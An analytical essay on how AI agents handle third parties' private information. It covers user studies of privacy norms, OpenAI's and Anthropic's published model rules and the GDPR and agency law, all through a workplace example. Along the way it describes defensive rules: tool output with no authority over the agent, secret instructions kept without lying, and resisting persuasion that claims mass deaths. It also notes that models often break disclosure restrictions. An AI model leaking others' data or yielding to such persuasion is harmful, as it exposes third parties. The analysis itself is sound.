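The kappa for omissions is low partly because annotators marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages. Two people who marked messages at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² ≈ 72% of the time, so 75.8% agreement is only slightly better than chance. Annotators also could not see the tool results, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message included the missing fact. Still, people may well differ more about what a recipient needs than about what is sensitive. They could agree that Sam's medical reason should stay out of the email but disagree about whether the client deserves some explanation.

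The task's design may have raised agreement about leaks. The stories sometimes stated which facts were confidential, although the instructions told annotators to use their own judgment. The annotation page also told them to put privacy first, and warned them if they preferred the only message they had marked as a leak. Their preferences are therefore poor evidence of how people would trade privacy against usefulness on their own. Agreement was higher than in Guo and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different cases and asked different questions, so the difference does not show that people agree more about agents' real messages.

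Because surveys are slow and expensive, researchers often use a model's judgments instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compared 13 models with 677 people who rated the privacy of texts. The models agreed with the average human rating more than people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with individual people. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested models that simulated particular users and concluded that the simulations cannot fully replace human judgments.

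### Whether users notice oversharing

An agent can avoid predicting preferences by showing the user a draft and letting them decide. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this with 300 people in the United States and six scenarios, such as replying to a mother's question about work. Participants wrote their own message, then saw one by an agent and said which they preferred or whether both were good. The researchers first mentioned privacy after participants had chosen, when they pointed out the sensitive items in the agent's draft and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

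Nearly half of participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. In their own drafts, participants disclosed an average of 15.7% of the items they later rated as harmful. The drafts they chose disclosed an average of 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's draft. Only 28.3% of participants belonged to a group that rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 21.3% accepted it, often liking how detailed and useful it was, and later rated some of its contents as harmful.

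The researchers chose agent drafts that contained all the sensitive items, so these figures do not measure how often users would approve a leak in practice. The drafts also came from models that are now old, which makes them weak evidence of how agents write today. The finding about people may be less dated. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users often did not realise that their oversight had lapsed. It then reports a study of 36 people using a coding agent, which is a different task from checking an email for secrets.

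Some users also choose not to check what their agents share. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, describes a woman who set up an email channel partly so that she would not have to read her agent's letters to real people. Another participant rarely interfered with her agent's diaries but stepped in when it disclosed her occupation on a public forum. Users may notice disclosures about themselves more readily than disclosures about other people.

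### Whose judgment counts

The studies collected judgments from people in quite different positions.

| Study | Who judged | Their stake in the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | ChatGPT users | Their own chat history, in imagined transfers |
| Guo and colleagues | Participants playing a sender, data subject or recipient | Whatever they imagined for that role |
| Tamber and colleagues | Outside annotators | None |
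| Zhang and colleagues | Participants playing the agent's user | Their imagined reputation and sometimes their own information |

None of these people judged a real disclosure of their own information by an agent, as Sam would. Outside annotators have no reason to favour Dana over Sam, but they don't know what either of them would mind. In a sample annotation that Tamber and colleagues reproduce, a healthcare administrator's agent emails a school about a child's eyesight and copies in the school nurse. The annotator marked copying the nurse as a leak, reasoning that the child and his mother might not want her to know. In the story, the nurse had asked for medical clearance, and nobody could ask the mother whether she minded.

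Data subjects may not be stricter than senders about what can be shared. Guo and colleagues compared senders, data subjects and recipients within the same scenarios and found no significant difference in overall acceptance. When the information was about someone other than the sender, data subjects reacted to identifiers much as senders did, while recipients were more tolerant of them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants rated disclosures of their own personal information as more harmful than some disclosures about others, but those ratings came from different scenarios. The comparison by Guo and colleagues isn't conclusive either, because participants only imagined being the data subject and might react differently if the information were really theirs. If it is roughly right, Dana would be a poor judge of Sam's wishes mainly because people differ so much from one another.

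A majority norm is useful when an agent cannot ask the person concerned. In the CIDER data, 74% of answers accepted the vaguest, anonymous version of a message, and 29% accepted the most detailed version with names. An agent that followed the majority would send the first and withhold the second, going against the wishes of roughly a quarter of people in each case. Wrongly sharing is the more serious mistake, because Dana can add a detail later but cannot make the client forget one. This is a reason to give more weight to a majority that objects to a disclosure than to one that accepts it. Caution can also do harm, since an email that left out a family's registration number could delay their food.

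A user's preferences should count for more when the information is the user's own. If Dana wants to tell a client about her own operation, it is hard to see why strangers' discomfort should stop her. But Sam's preference is the one that matters for his appointment, and Dana's assistant would be learning from Dana's past choices. Zhang and colleagues argue that social norms should take precedence over a user's preferences when the information is about someone else. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that users should not be the sole authority. Neither argument requires an agent to follow the majority against Sam's stated wishes. If he had told Dana that clients could know, his consent would normally be enough for the assistant to tell them.

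### Common expectations and justified ones

Even if all respondents agreed on a norm, that would not show that the norm is a good one. The word "expectation" can be misleading here, because people may expect something to happen without thinking it acceptable. Tran and colleagues' respondents doubted that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private, and this worried them. A developer who treated those doubts as a norm would be using them to justify the loss of privacy that respondents feared.

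Behaviour does not settle the question either. In the same survey, 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. They may care less about privacy than they say, or they may have wanted help badly enough to accept a risk they disliked. Zhang and colleagues recommend relying on "informed preferences", meaning what people want once someone has pointed out the privacy implications. This would correct for implications people had overlooked, but informed people can still prefer something that wrongs somebody else.

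In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, participants played a therapist who posts on Facebook about a patient's recovery. On average, they saw little harm in disclosing the details. One participant wrote a post that named the patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober, to make the treatment look more effective. A therapist owes the patient confidentiality even if many people would tolerate such a post.

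## What do AI developers tell their models about whose information to protect?

Professional codes spell out a therapist's duty of confidentiality. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the companies use to train their models. Both companies explain in detail whose instructions a model should follow, but say much less about whose information it should protect.

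In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 Model Spec with the previous edition and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, although OpenAI had changed some rules that affect disclosure.

### How OpenAI ranks instructions

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec gives a level of authority to every instruction, whether in the spec itself or in the conversation. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

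| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing |
| System | The Model Spec, or a system message from OpenAI | Root rules; OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | The business that built the application; some OpenAI defaults | Higher levels; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| User | The person using the application; some OpenAI defaults | Higher levels; users and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
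| Guideline | The Model Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, attachments and the model's own earlier messages | These count as information unless a higher level delegates authority to them |

Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Mowshowitz adds in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that explicit instructions override implicit ones. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction.

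A ranking like this settles many disputes between Dana and her employer. If the employer's standing instructions forbid discounts below a certain figure and Dana asks the assistant to offer one, the assistant should follow the employer. But a ranking only helps when instructions conflict. If Dana and her employer both wanted the client to know about Sam's appointment, the ranking would not account for Sam's claim over that information.

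In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model that it is a library assistant and can output any book in full, and a user asks for the text of a children's story. The model should refuse, because a root-level rule protects authors' rights. The developer outranks the user, but that rank doesn't entitle the developer to give away someone else's book.

OpenAI gives developers broad latitude within the limits set by its root-level and system-level rules. It reasons that developers who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. That argument applies better to someone choosing a shopping app than to Dana, whose employer chose the assistant for her.

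### Anthropic's looser ranking

Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator's messages like those of a relatively trusted manager. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, but should give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. By default, Claude should treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Operators can widen or narrow what users may do. When several people share an agent, operators can also tell Claude who has authority over what.

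Anthropic says this is not a strict hierarchy, because users have some protections that operators cannot remove. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and it should not manipulate users against their own interests. It should also refuse to take part in illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection and privacy violations.

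This is the firmest privacy protection Claude's constitution gives users. If Dana's employer told the assistant to search her inbox unlawfully for signs of pregnancy, the assistant should refuse. Sam isn't a user of Dana's assistant, so he relies on more general duties. Anthropic lists privacy among the many values Claude should weigh when an action might cause harm. It also wants Claude to act as a conscientious professional would, which includes handling entrusted information responsibly and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

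Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. None concerns ordinary privacy, so Claude is supposed to weigh Sam's privacy against Dana's request. OpenAI has a privacy rule at root level, so neither Dana nor her employer can override it.

### OpenAI's privacy rule

The "Protect people's privacy" section of the 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules forbids the model to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For public figures, the model can give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, if a user asks for the Toronto mayor's phone number, the model should give the office number but not a personal one. It should also list estate agents' contact details, because the agents advertise them. It should not compile the home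 addresses and card numbers of a company's employees for someone proposing a business partnership.

OpenAI adds that whether information is private or sensitive "depends in part on context". The same edition also treats sensitive personal data as restricted content and allows no "contextual" exceptions, apart from one for material the user supplied. These statements are compatible if the model uses context to decide whether a fact is sensitive, but not to justify disclosing a fact it has judged sensitive. The model therefore needs to judge sensitivity correctly. For example, an HR officer who asks a staff system for an employee's home address is making an ordinary request, and a root-level ban would make the system useless unless the model recognised that the address was not private from HR.

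The examples also all involve a user asking the model for facts about a stranger, and the risk is that the user will learn them. Dana already knows about Sam's appointment, so the risk in her case is that her assistant will tell someone else.

OpenAI addressed this second direction more directly in 2026, in a new subsection called "Consider context carefully". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it covers what a model should do with earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". OpenAI now also asks for "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for a private answer to the user may be out of place in an email, a chat message or a document. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who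 once told the model that she was pregnant and later asks for a message to her colleagues about a change of restaurant. The model must not reveal the pregnancy in that message.

This is close to the case of Dana's home address, which the assistant shouldn't put in an email just because it has it. It is easier than Sam's case, however, because the pregnant user is the data subject, the person who confided the fact and the principal, so nobody's instructions conflict with anybody's privacy. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new edition's examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which seems fair here. A more useful example would have a user ask the model to tell colleagues about someone else's pregnancy.

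### Text that the user supplied

The exception to the ban on sensitive personal data applies when the user supplies the data and asks the model to transform it. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in a directory of alumni who have agreed to share their details with other alumni, and asks the model to rearrange it into columns for names and phone numbers. The model should comply because the user already has the information and could do the job with a simpler tool, so refusing would protect nobody. The model still shouldn't add other private details or help if the user clearly intends harm.

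This reasoning is good as long as the result goes back to the user, but it is weaker for an agent that can send it to someone else. The same user could ask an agent, in a single request, to tidy the directory and email it to a marketing company. The text would be the same, but the alumni had agreed to share it only with one another.

### Secret instructions

Operators often want to keep their standing instructions secret from users. Both companies allow this, but they limit how the model may keep the secret.

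OpenAI calls the protected material "privileged information". It includes OpenAI's system messages, OpenAI's non-public policies and the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI withholds the reasoning partly because it may contain content that breaks the rules and partly for competitive reasons. The model should not reveal privileged information even indirectly, for example by paraphrasing it or confirming a user's guess. A developer's instructions are privileged if the developer asks the model to keep them private or if the model can infer that it should. The detailed instructions of a company's customer-service bot would normally qualify, but a note to use metric units would not. The model may refuse to discuss its instructions, but it should not lie about whether they exist.

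Anthropic's position is similar. Claude can decline to repeat an operator's instructions, and if the operator has not mentioned confidentiality, Claude should consider how sensitive the instructions look. It should not claim to have no instructions, even if the operator tells it to, because Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to anyone it interacts with. An operator can also give Claude another name and personality and decline to reveal which company's model it uses, but Claude should not directly deny being Claude.

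So an operator can make an agent withhold something but can't make it pretend there is nothing to withhold. This protects Dana. If she asks whether the assistant has instructions about sick pay and it declines to answer, she at least knows to ask HR, which she would have no reason to do if it falsely said it had none.

Rank gives a party some control over information, but only by letting it keep its own instructions secret from lower-ranking parties. OpenAI can keep system messages from developers, and developers can keep their messages from users. Users can't keep their messages from the operator, because the operator's software carries them to the model. A party's control over its instructions doesn't extend to other facts it includes in them. If Dana's employer wrote Sam's diagnosis into the standing instructions, the employer's wish for confidentiality would protect the diagnosis from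 Dana, but it would not give the employer the right to publish it.

Published rules partly make up for not seeing the instructions themselves, because users can find out what operators may not do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The company's commitment in the 2025 edition is narrower, promising transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encouraged other businesses, including the one behind Dana's assistant, to do the same but did not require it.

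### Tools, web addresses and outside authorities

OpenAI classes a tool request that contains sensitive user data as a "side effect", alongside sending emails and spending money. It tells its models to minimize such effects and to consider whether they can trust both the tool and the recipient. Even a reputable tool can be risky if the recipient asks for information the task doesn't need.

In the main example, a user gives their income and social security number and asks whether they qualify for a US tax credit. The model searches the web and finds a page that recommends an "instant" check at a web address with blanks for both figures. The model should not fill in the blanks. It should keep looking for an official source and answer from the income alone.

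In 2025 this example belonged to a root-level section. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition makes the section on controlling side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. He regrets the change, though the answer he got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The lower level is easy to defend when the web address contains the user's own tax details, since the user bears the risk, but harder to defend when it contains details about somebody else. OpenAI may be relying on its other rules in that case. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information as a purpose of the root level.

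OpenAI also restricts how agents hand work to one another. In the 2025 edition, it wants the model and the user to share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", including what data the task needs and when the agent must stop for approval. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, and any sub-agent must stay within it. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction not to get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. These rules would bar Dana's assistant from passing her whole inbox to a scheduling agent and justifying it as mere delegation. But the people whose emails are in the inbox have no say in the scope.

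Both companies are strictest about disclosures an agent makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's 2025 edition forbids the model to act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI itself monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules, but its position here is close to a rule. Although it accepts that reporting severe misconduct to an outside party could in principle be justified, it wants Claude to basically rule this out for now. It says that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes would have serious consequences and that society has not prepared for AI whistleblowers.

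### Dana's assistant under both sets of rules

The rules are clear about Dana's home address and the vendor's access key. The address is Dana's own information, so she can tell the assistant to give it to a taxi company, but the assistant should not share it otherwise. The key should go only to the vendor's server.

The case for withholding the employer's lowest acceptable price is nearly as clear. The client isn't a principal, so the assistant doesn't have to answer if the client emails to ask for that price, and the assistant can infer that the employer wants it kept confidential. If the client were talking to Claude directly, Claude could still decline to discuss the employer's limit, but it could not say that the current offer was the lowest possible when it knew otherwise.

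The vendor's licensed records are a harder case because neither company defines a role for the owner of a tool. OpenAI discusses that owner mainly as someone who might misuse what the model sends. The vendor might attach a notice to each record saying that customers must not share it outside their company. Under both sets of rules, the notice has no authority of its own, because it falls under the same provision that stops an attacker's text from commanding the agent.

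The assistant can still take the notice seriously. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI lets models follow instructions in tool output that are clearly intended and low risk, and tells them to seek clarification if an intended instruction could have serious side effects. A request not to share a record is usually low risk, unlike a request to send it somewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to consider that a document contains instructions when it decides how to serve its principals. Under both approaches, the notice is evidence of what the vendor expects. The employer could give the notice more weight by copying the licence terms into the assistant's standing instructions, but could also delete them later. OpenAI's rule on creators' rights might help the vendor too, although its examples are song lyrics, books and paywalled news articles, which are quite different from a table of customer records.

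The case of Sam's appointment depends most on judgement. If Dana only wants to move the meeting, OpenAI's new rule on context and Anthropic's professional standard both favour a message that just says Sam is unavailable. The case is harder if she tells the assistant to explain why. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, the model has to decide whether a colleague's medical appointment is private in an email to a client. If it is, the privacy rule overrides Dana's instruction and the assistant should not mention the appointment.

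However, if Dana typed the reason into her request instead of leaving the assistant to find it in her calendar, she would be supplying the sensitive text and asking the assistant to turn it into an email. That seems to fall under the exception for transforming content. OpenAI probably didn't intend Sam's privacy to depend on whether Dana typed the reason herself, but the wording allows that reading.

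Claude would have to balance Dana's freedom to run her own correspondence against a modest harm to Sam. It would probably suggest leaving out the medical reason, then do as Dana decided. Anthropic wants Claude to flag a course of action that looks mistaken but respect the principal's final decision. That is sensible for a manager's choices about a project, but it assumes that the decision belongs to the principal.

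An agent that is unsure could ask, and both companies encourage this, but Dana's assistant would be asking Dana, not Sam. OpenAI's 2025 edition describes a user in a difficult situation with a peer. The model can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it should never message them on its own initiative. Few people would want an assistant that contacted their colleagues unprompted, but this rule means that Dana's assistant can't check with Sam unless she tells it to. Otherwise, it can only suggest that she ask him.

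Third parties have some influence on how a model interprets instructions. In its 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the model to consider third parties' plausible preferences when interpreting an instruction. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 edition includes a value called "care", which involves attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and new defaults on following social norms. Sam's likely wishes can therefore shape the email if Dana's request is vague. They count for less if her request is explicit, because a principal can override a default. Cornelißen adds that preferences the model has inferred can never override explicit instructions at the same level or above.

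### Strict ranking or judgement

OpenAI favours ranked rules mainly because they make a model's behaviour easier to predict. In the 2025 edition, it concedes that a model could in theory derive many answers from general principles, but argues that doing this on the fly is impractical and makes behaviour harder for people to predict. A firm ranking also makes it harder to persuade a model to break a rule. OpenAI tells its models not to let lower-level text change how they read a higher-level rule, even if the text claims that thousands of people will die otherwise. This helps considerably with disclosure, since many leaks begin when someone gives a plausible reason why a rule doesn't apply.

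Ranked rules are predictable only if models follow them. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the models that Dong and colleagues tested often broke explicit restrictions on disclosure. Models also still need judgement to apply a ranking. OpenAI's rules in effect leave them to judge what words such as "private" mean, so two models could agree completely about who outranks whom and still send the client different emails about Sam.

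Anthropic, by contrast, argues that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can lead to bad outcomes when followed rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. It also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when people discussed their feelings, even when this didn't help them, Claude might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs. A privacy rule could go wrong in a similar way, since a model that had learned to withhold every health detail might leave an allergy out of a message to a school kitchen.

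OpenAI has moved some way towards this view, arguing in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can exercise good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Mowshowitz still considers the Model Spec a set of rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the gap has if anything widened. He objects that OpenAI treated instructions to be kind and to love humanity as matters of style and removed them. On disclosure, the companies look closer than he suggests, because contextual integrity requires a good deal of judgement.

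In a passage of the new edition that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. The model may point out what a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. The same warning would apply to guessing that Sam wouldn't mind. Judgement can also be inconsistent, as Thornton and colleagues found when they repeated identical labelling requests.

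Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder for a manipulator to get around. It favours them when mistakes would be serious, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Disclosing other people's information often meets all three conditions, because nobody can undo a disclosure and outsiders have reason to try to extract the information. By Anthropic's own criteria, there is a fair case for a firmer default protecting third parties than the one in its constitution. A developer adopting such a default would still need to specify whose consent could lift it, which neither company does in general terms.

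Some of these gaps are deliberate, because the companies expect others to add their own rules. Cornelißen advises teams that use ChatGPT's memory to decide for themselves what belongs in it, and to keep third parties' personal data out. Both companies also expect their models to respect the law, which may protect Sam or the vendor where a developer's ranking does not. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI notes that the applicable law may depend on context, such as where the developer and the user are located, but does not mention where the data subject lives.

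## What does the law let each party decide?

A data subject's legal protection can depend heavily on where they live. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to organisations established in the European Union, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If Dana, Sam and their employer are all in Ireland, the GDPR prevents Dana or her employer from simply deciding to let the client learn why Sam is busy. Sam would have much less protection in the United States.

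### Sam's appointment under the GDPR

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so it includes even the fact that Sam is busy from 10 to 11. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, and sending it to someone counts as use. One is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which requires that the organisation has a genuine interest, that using the data is necessary for that interest, and that the person's own interests do not outweigh it. An employer arranging a meeting could easily rely on this ground to tell a client that Sam is unavailable.

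The medical reason is harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including health, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception covers duties under employment law, which is why HR can process a sick note. No exception covers courtesy to a client, so the employer would in practice need Sam's explicit consent.

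The Court of Justice of the EU interprets "health" broadly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer had written on her web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court held that this was health data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held the same for online orders of pharmacy-only medicines, even when no prescription was needed. "Sam has a medical appointment" is therefore probably health data, although it includes no diagnosis. Information can also be sensitive because of what others can infer from it. In 2022, the court held that publishing the name of an official's partner could amount to processing data about sexual orientation.

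Consent must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, doubts that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. It accepts exceptions where employees face no adverse consequences whichever answer they give. If Dana asked Sam whether he minded the client knowing, and he clearly felt able to say no, his agreement might be valid.

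Two general principles also apply. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation lets it use only what is necessary for the purpose. The note about Sam's appointment is in the calendar so that nobody books that hour, and the client doesn't need to know the reason when a meeting is moved.

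Minimisation is a weak protection on its own because the organisation chooses the purpose, which determines what data is necessary. Dana's employer could declare that its assistant's purpose is to keep clients fully informed. Purpose limitation makes it harder to apply that new purpose to an old calendar note, and the employer would still need an exception under Article 9.

Agents make both principles harder to apply because people give them open-ended tasks. The UK has its own, very similar version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* lists an agent's purposes among the new risks the regulator identified. An instruction like "Handle my email" is clear enough for an assistant to follow, but it does little to explain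 why the assistant needs Sam's medical information.

The ICO's report was the first on agents by a data-protection regulator, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, but it is not formal guidance. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the ICO did not try to prescribe detailed safeguards. Businesses therefore still have to work out most answers from general rules.

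### Who is responsible for the email

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and must follow its documented instructions. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on these roles, finalised in 2021, processors may decide technical details such as which software to use, but the controller must decide the essentials, including whose data to use, how long to keep it and who may receive it.

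If Dana's assistant emails Sam's medical reason to the client, the employer is almost certainly the controller, because it chose to use an assistant for client correspondence and connected it to the calendar. Dana is normally neither a controller nor a processor, since she acts under the employer's authority. The company that supplies the model would usually be a processor, but it would become a controller if it used the emails for its own purposes, such as training a new model. The client becomes a controller of its own copy once it stores the message for its business.

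The assistant has no legal role of its own, even if it chose to include the reason without anyone asking. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report* notes that agents have no legal personality, however autonomous they are. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate into their systems. Dana's employer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody there had decided to tell the client.

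techUK's *New ICO Tech Futures report on agentic AI* points out that roles are harder to assign when several companies supply parts of an agent. One company may supply the model, another the software that runs it and a third the calendar. A company's legal role depends on what it actually decides, even if a contract calls it a processor. If the software company decided which outside services received the employer's data, and the employer had no real say, there would be a good argument that the software company was a controller too.

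The answer also changes with the assistant Dana uses and her reason for using it.

| What Dana does | Likely controller of the disclosure | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the employer's assistant to reschedule with the client | The employer | The employer needs a legal ground, and an Article 9 exception for the medical reason |
| Uses the employer's assistant to embarrass Sam | Dana, because the purpose is her own | Dana is liable; the employer may be too if its safeguards were poor |
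| Uses a private assistant at home to email the client | Probably the employer if it tolerates private tools; possibly Dana if it forbids them | The GDPR applies because the email is work |
| Uses a private assistant at home to tell her sister about Sam | Dana, if the GDPR applied to her | The household exemption covers Dana, but not the assistant's provider |

Under the household exemption, the GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activity by individuals. The exemption depends on the activity, so a client email does not become private when someone takes the laptop home. Even private activity can fall outside it if the information is made public. Mrs Lindqvist could not rely on the exemption because she had published news of her colleague's injury to an indefinite number of people on the internet. For the same reason, it would probably not cover an assistant's post about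 Sam on Dana's public social media page.

The exemption does not cover companies that provide the means for household activity. If Dana's private assistant stores what she wrote about Sam, the assistant's provider still has duties under the GDPR and is a controller for anything it does for its own purposes. Sam might then have GDPR rights against a company he has never heard of, but not against Dana, who revealed his secret. That company may also hold a lot of data about him from other people's assistants. techUK lists the build-up of data in personal assistants as another of the ICO's concerns.

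### What Sam can do afterwards

Sam can ask the employer for a copy of his data, have mistakes corrected, object to some uses and sometimes have data erased. He can also complain to the regulator and claim compensation if a breach harmed him. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can normally find out exactly who received their data, so Sam could learn that the client knows. In a second case that year, about a Finnish bank, the court held that people usually have no right to the names of employees who looked at their data on their employer's instructions, so Sam might never learn that Dana was involved.

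These rights mostly help Sam after the disclosure, and they depend on the employer's records. If the records included the assistant's emails but not the arguments of its tool calls, the employer could tell Sam about the client but not about a search company that had received the name of his clinic.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but excludes the records an organisation holds as an employer. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to keep the results of medical examinations and enquiries confidential, but Sam volunteered the information to a colleague. He could try suing for public disclosure of private facts, but courts generally require publicity, and an email to one client is unlikely to be enough. California's privacy law gives employees of larger businesses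 some rights over sensitive information. In most other states, Dana's employer would face few legal obstacles to telling the client.

### The duties of a human agent

A human secretary would have duties beyond data protection. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, sets out what agents owe their principals, the people they act for. Under section 8.05, an agent may not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party. Dana is her employer's agent in this sense, so she would break the duty if she told the client the lowest acceptable price as a favour.

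The agent owes this duty to the principal, who can release the agent from it. The duty therefore protects the price but does little for Sam, who isn't Dana's principal. Agency law, like the AI developers' rankings, lets the party who gives the instructions decide what stays confidential.

Under professional secrecy, by contrast, a company doctor who examines Sam owes him confidentiality, and the company cannot waive it by ordering the doctor to send over the file. A lawyer owes this duty to the client even when somebody else pays the bill. Courts in England and Ireland also enforce confidences between people with no professional relationship. They usually consider whether the information was confidential, whether the recipient should have understood that it was given in confidence, and whether the recipient used it without authority. Sam could argue that Dana knew why he had told her and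 was not free to pass it on. His claim would be uncertain over something so minor, but the employer could not give it up for him.

None of these duties binds the assistant. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can be neither an agent nor a principal. A business that replaces a secretary with software therefore loses a legal protection. The secretary owed the employer confidentiality by law, but the software's provider may owe only what it promises in a contract that it usually wrote.

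In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed a way to close a similar gap. He argued that people depend on online services much as they depend on doctors and lawyers. They hand over sensitive information, cannot see what happens to it, and trust the company partly because it invites them to. He concluded that online companies of this kind should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. The argument is stronger for an agent that reads its user's entire inbox and writes letters in their name.

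Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. They argued that if a company makes money by exploiting its users' data, its directors can't be loyal to both groups, and a vague duty to users may mainly serve to make the business look respectable. This objection is strong against advertising companies but weaker against a provider that earns its money from subscriptions. It is weaker still against a plain duty of confidentiality, which is easier to define than loyalty.

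There is little reason to impose duties on the software itself. A program has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose, and its provider might try to blame it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) suggests holding the people and companies that design and deploy AI to objective standards of conduct instead. A court would then ask whether the assistant's email met the standard expected of a careful human in the same job, without asking what the software intended.

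A duty of loyalty to users could even make Sam's position worse. If the assistant's provider had to put Dana's interests first, and Dana would benefit from giving the client a sympathetic excuse, protecting Sam's privacy would conflict with that duty. A rule that protected him would have to be more like a doctor's duty of confidentiality, owed to the person the information concerns regardless of who gives the orders.

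### Claims of tool owners

The vendor of the customer database can rely first on its contract with Dana's employer. The employer agreed to the licence, even though a licence notice inside a record may have no authority over the assistant. If the assistant sends the client a record that the licence forbids sharing, the employer is in breach, whether or not the assistant noticed the term and whatever Dana told it to do. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the vendor would usually have no contractual claim against the client.

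Trade-secret law can reach further. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, information qualifies if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. US federal law has a similar definition. The employer's lowest price could qualify, and so could the vendor's records if the vendor restricts access to them. A recipient who knows, or ought to know, that someone disclosed the secret unlawfully is not allowed to use it. If the assistant accidentally sent the client the lowest price in a file marked "internal: pricing limits", the client could be liable for exploiting the mistake.

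The reasonable-steps requirement gives businesses a reason to be careful with agents. An employer that loaded its pricing strategy into an assistant with no restrictions on outgoing messages might struggle to show that it had tried to keep the strategy secret. The EU directive also makes an exception for people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the public interest, so an employer could not count on trade-secret law to hide an instruction to mislead staff about sick pay.

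Under European law, a vendor that invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting data can also stop others from extracting a substantial part of its database, even if the individual facts are not secret. US law gives no such right. The Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that the facts in a telephone directory were free to copy, however much work went into collecting them.

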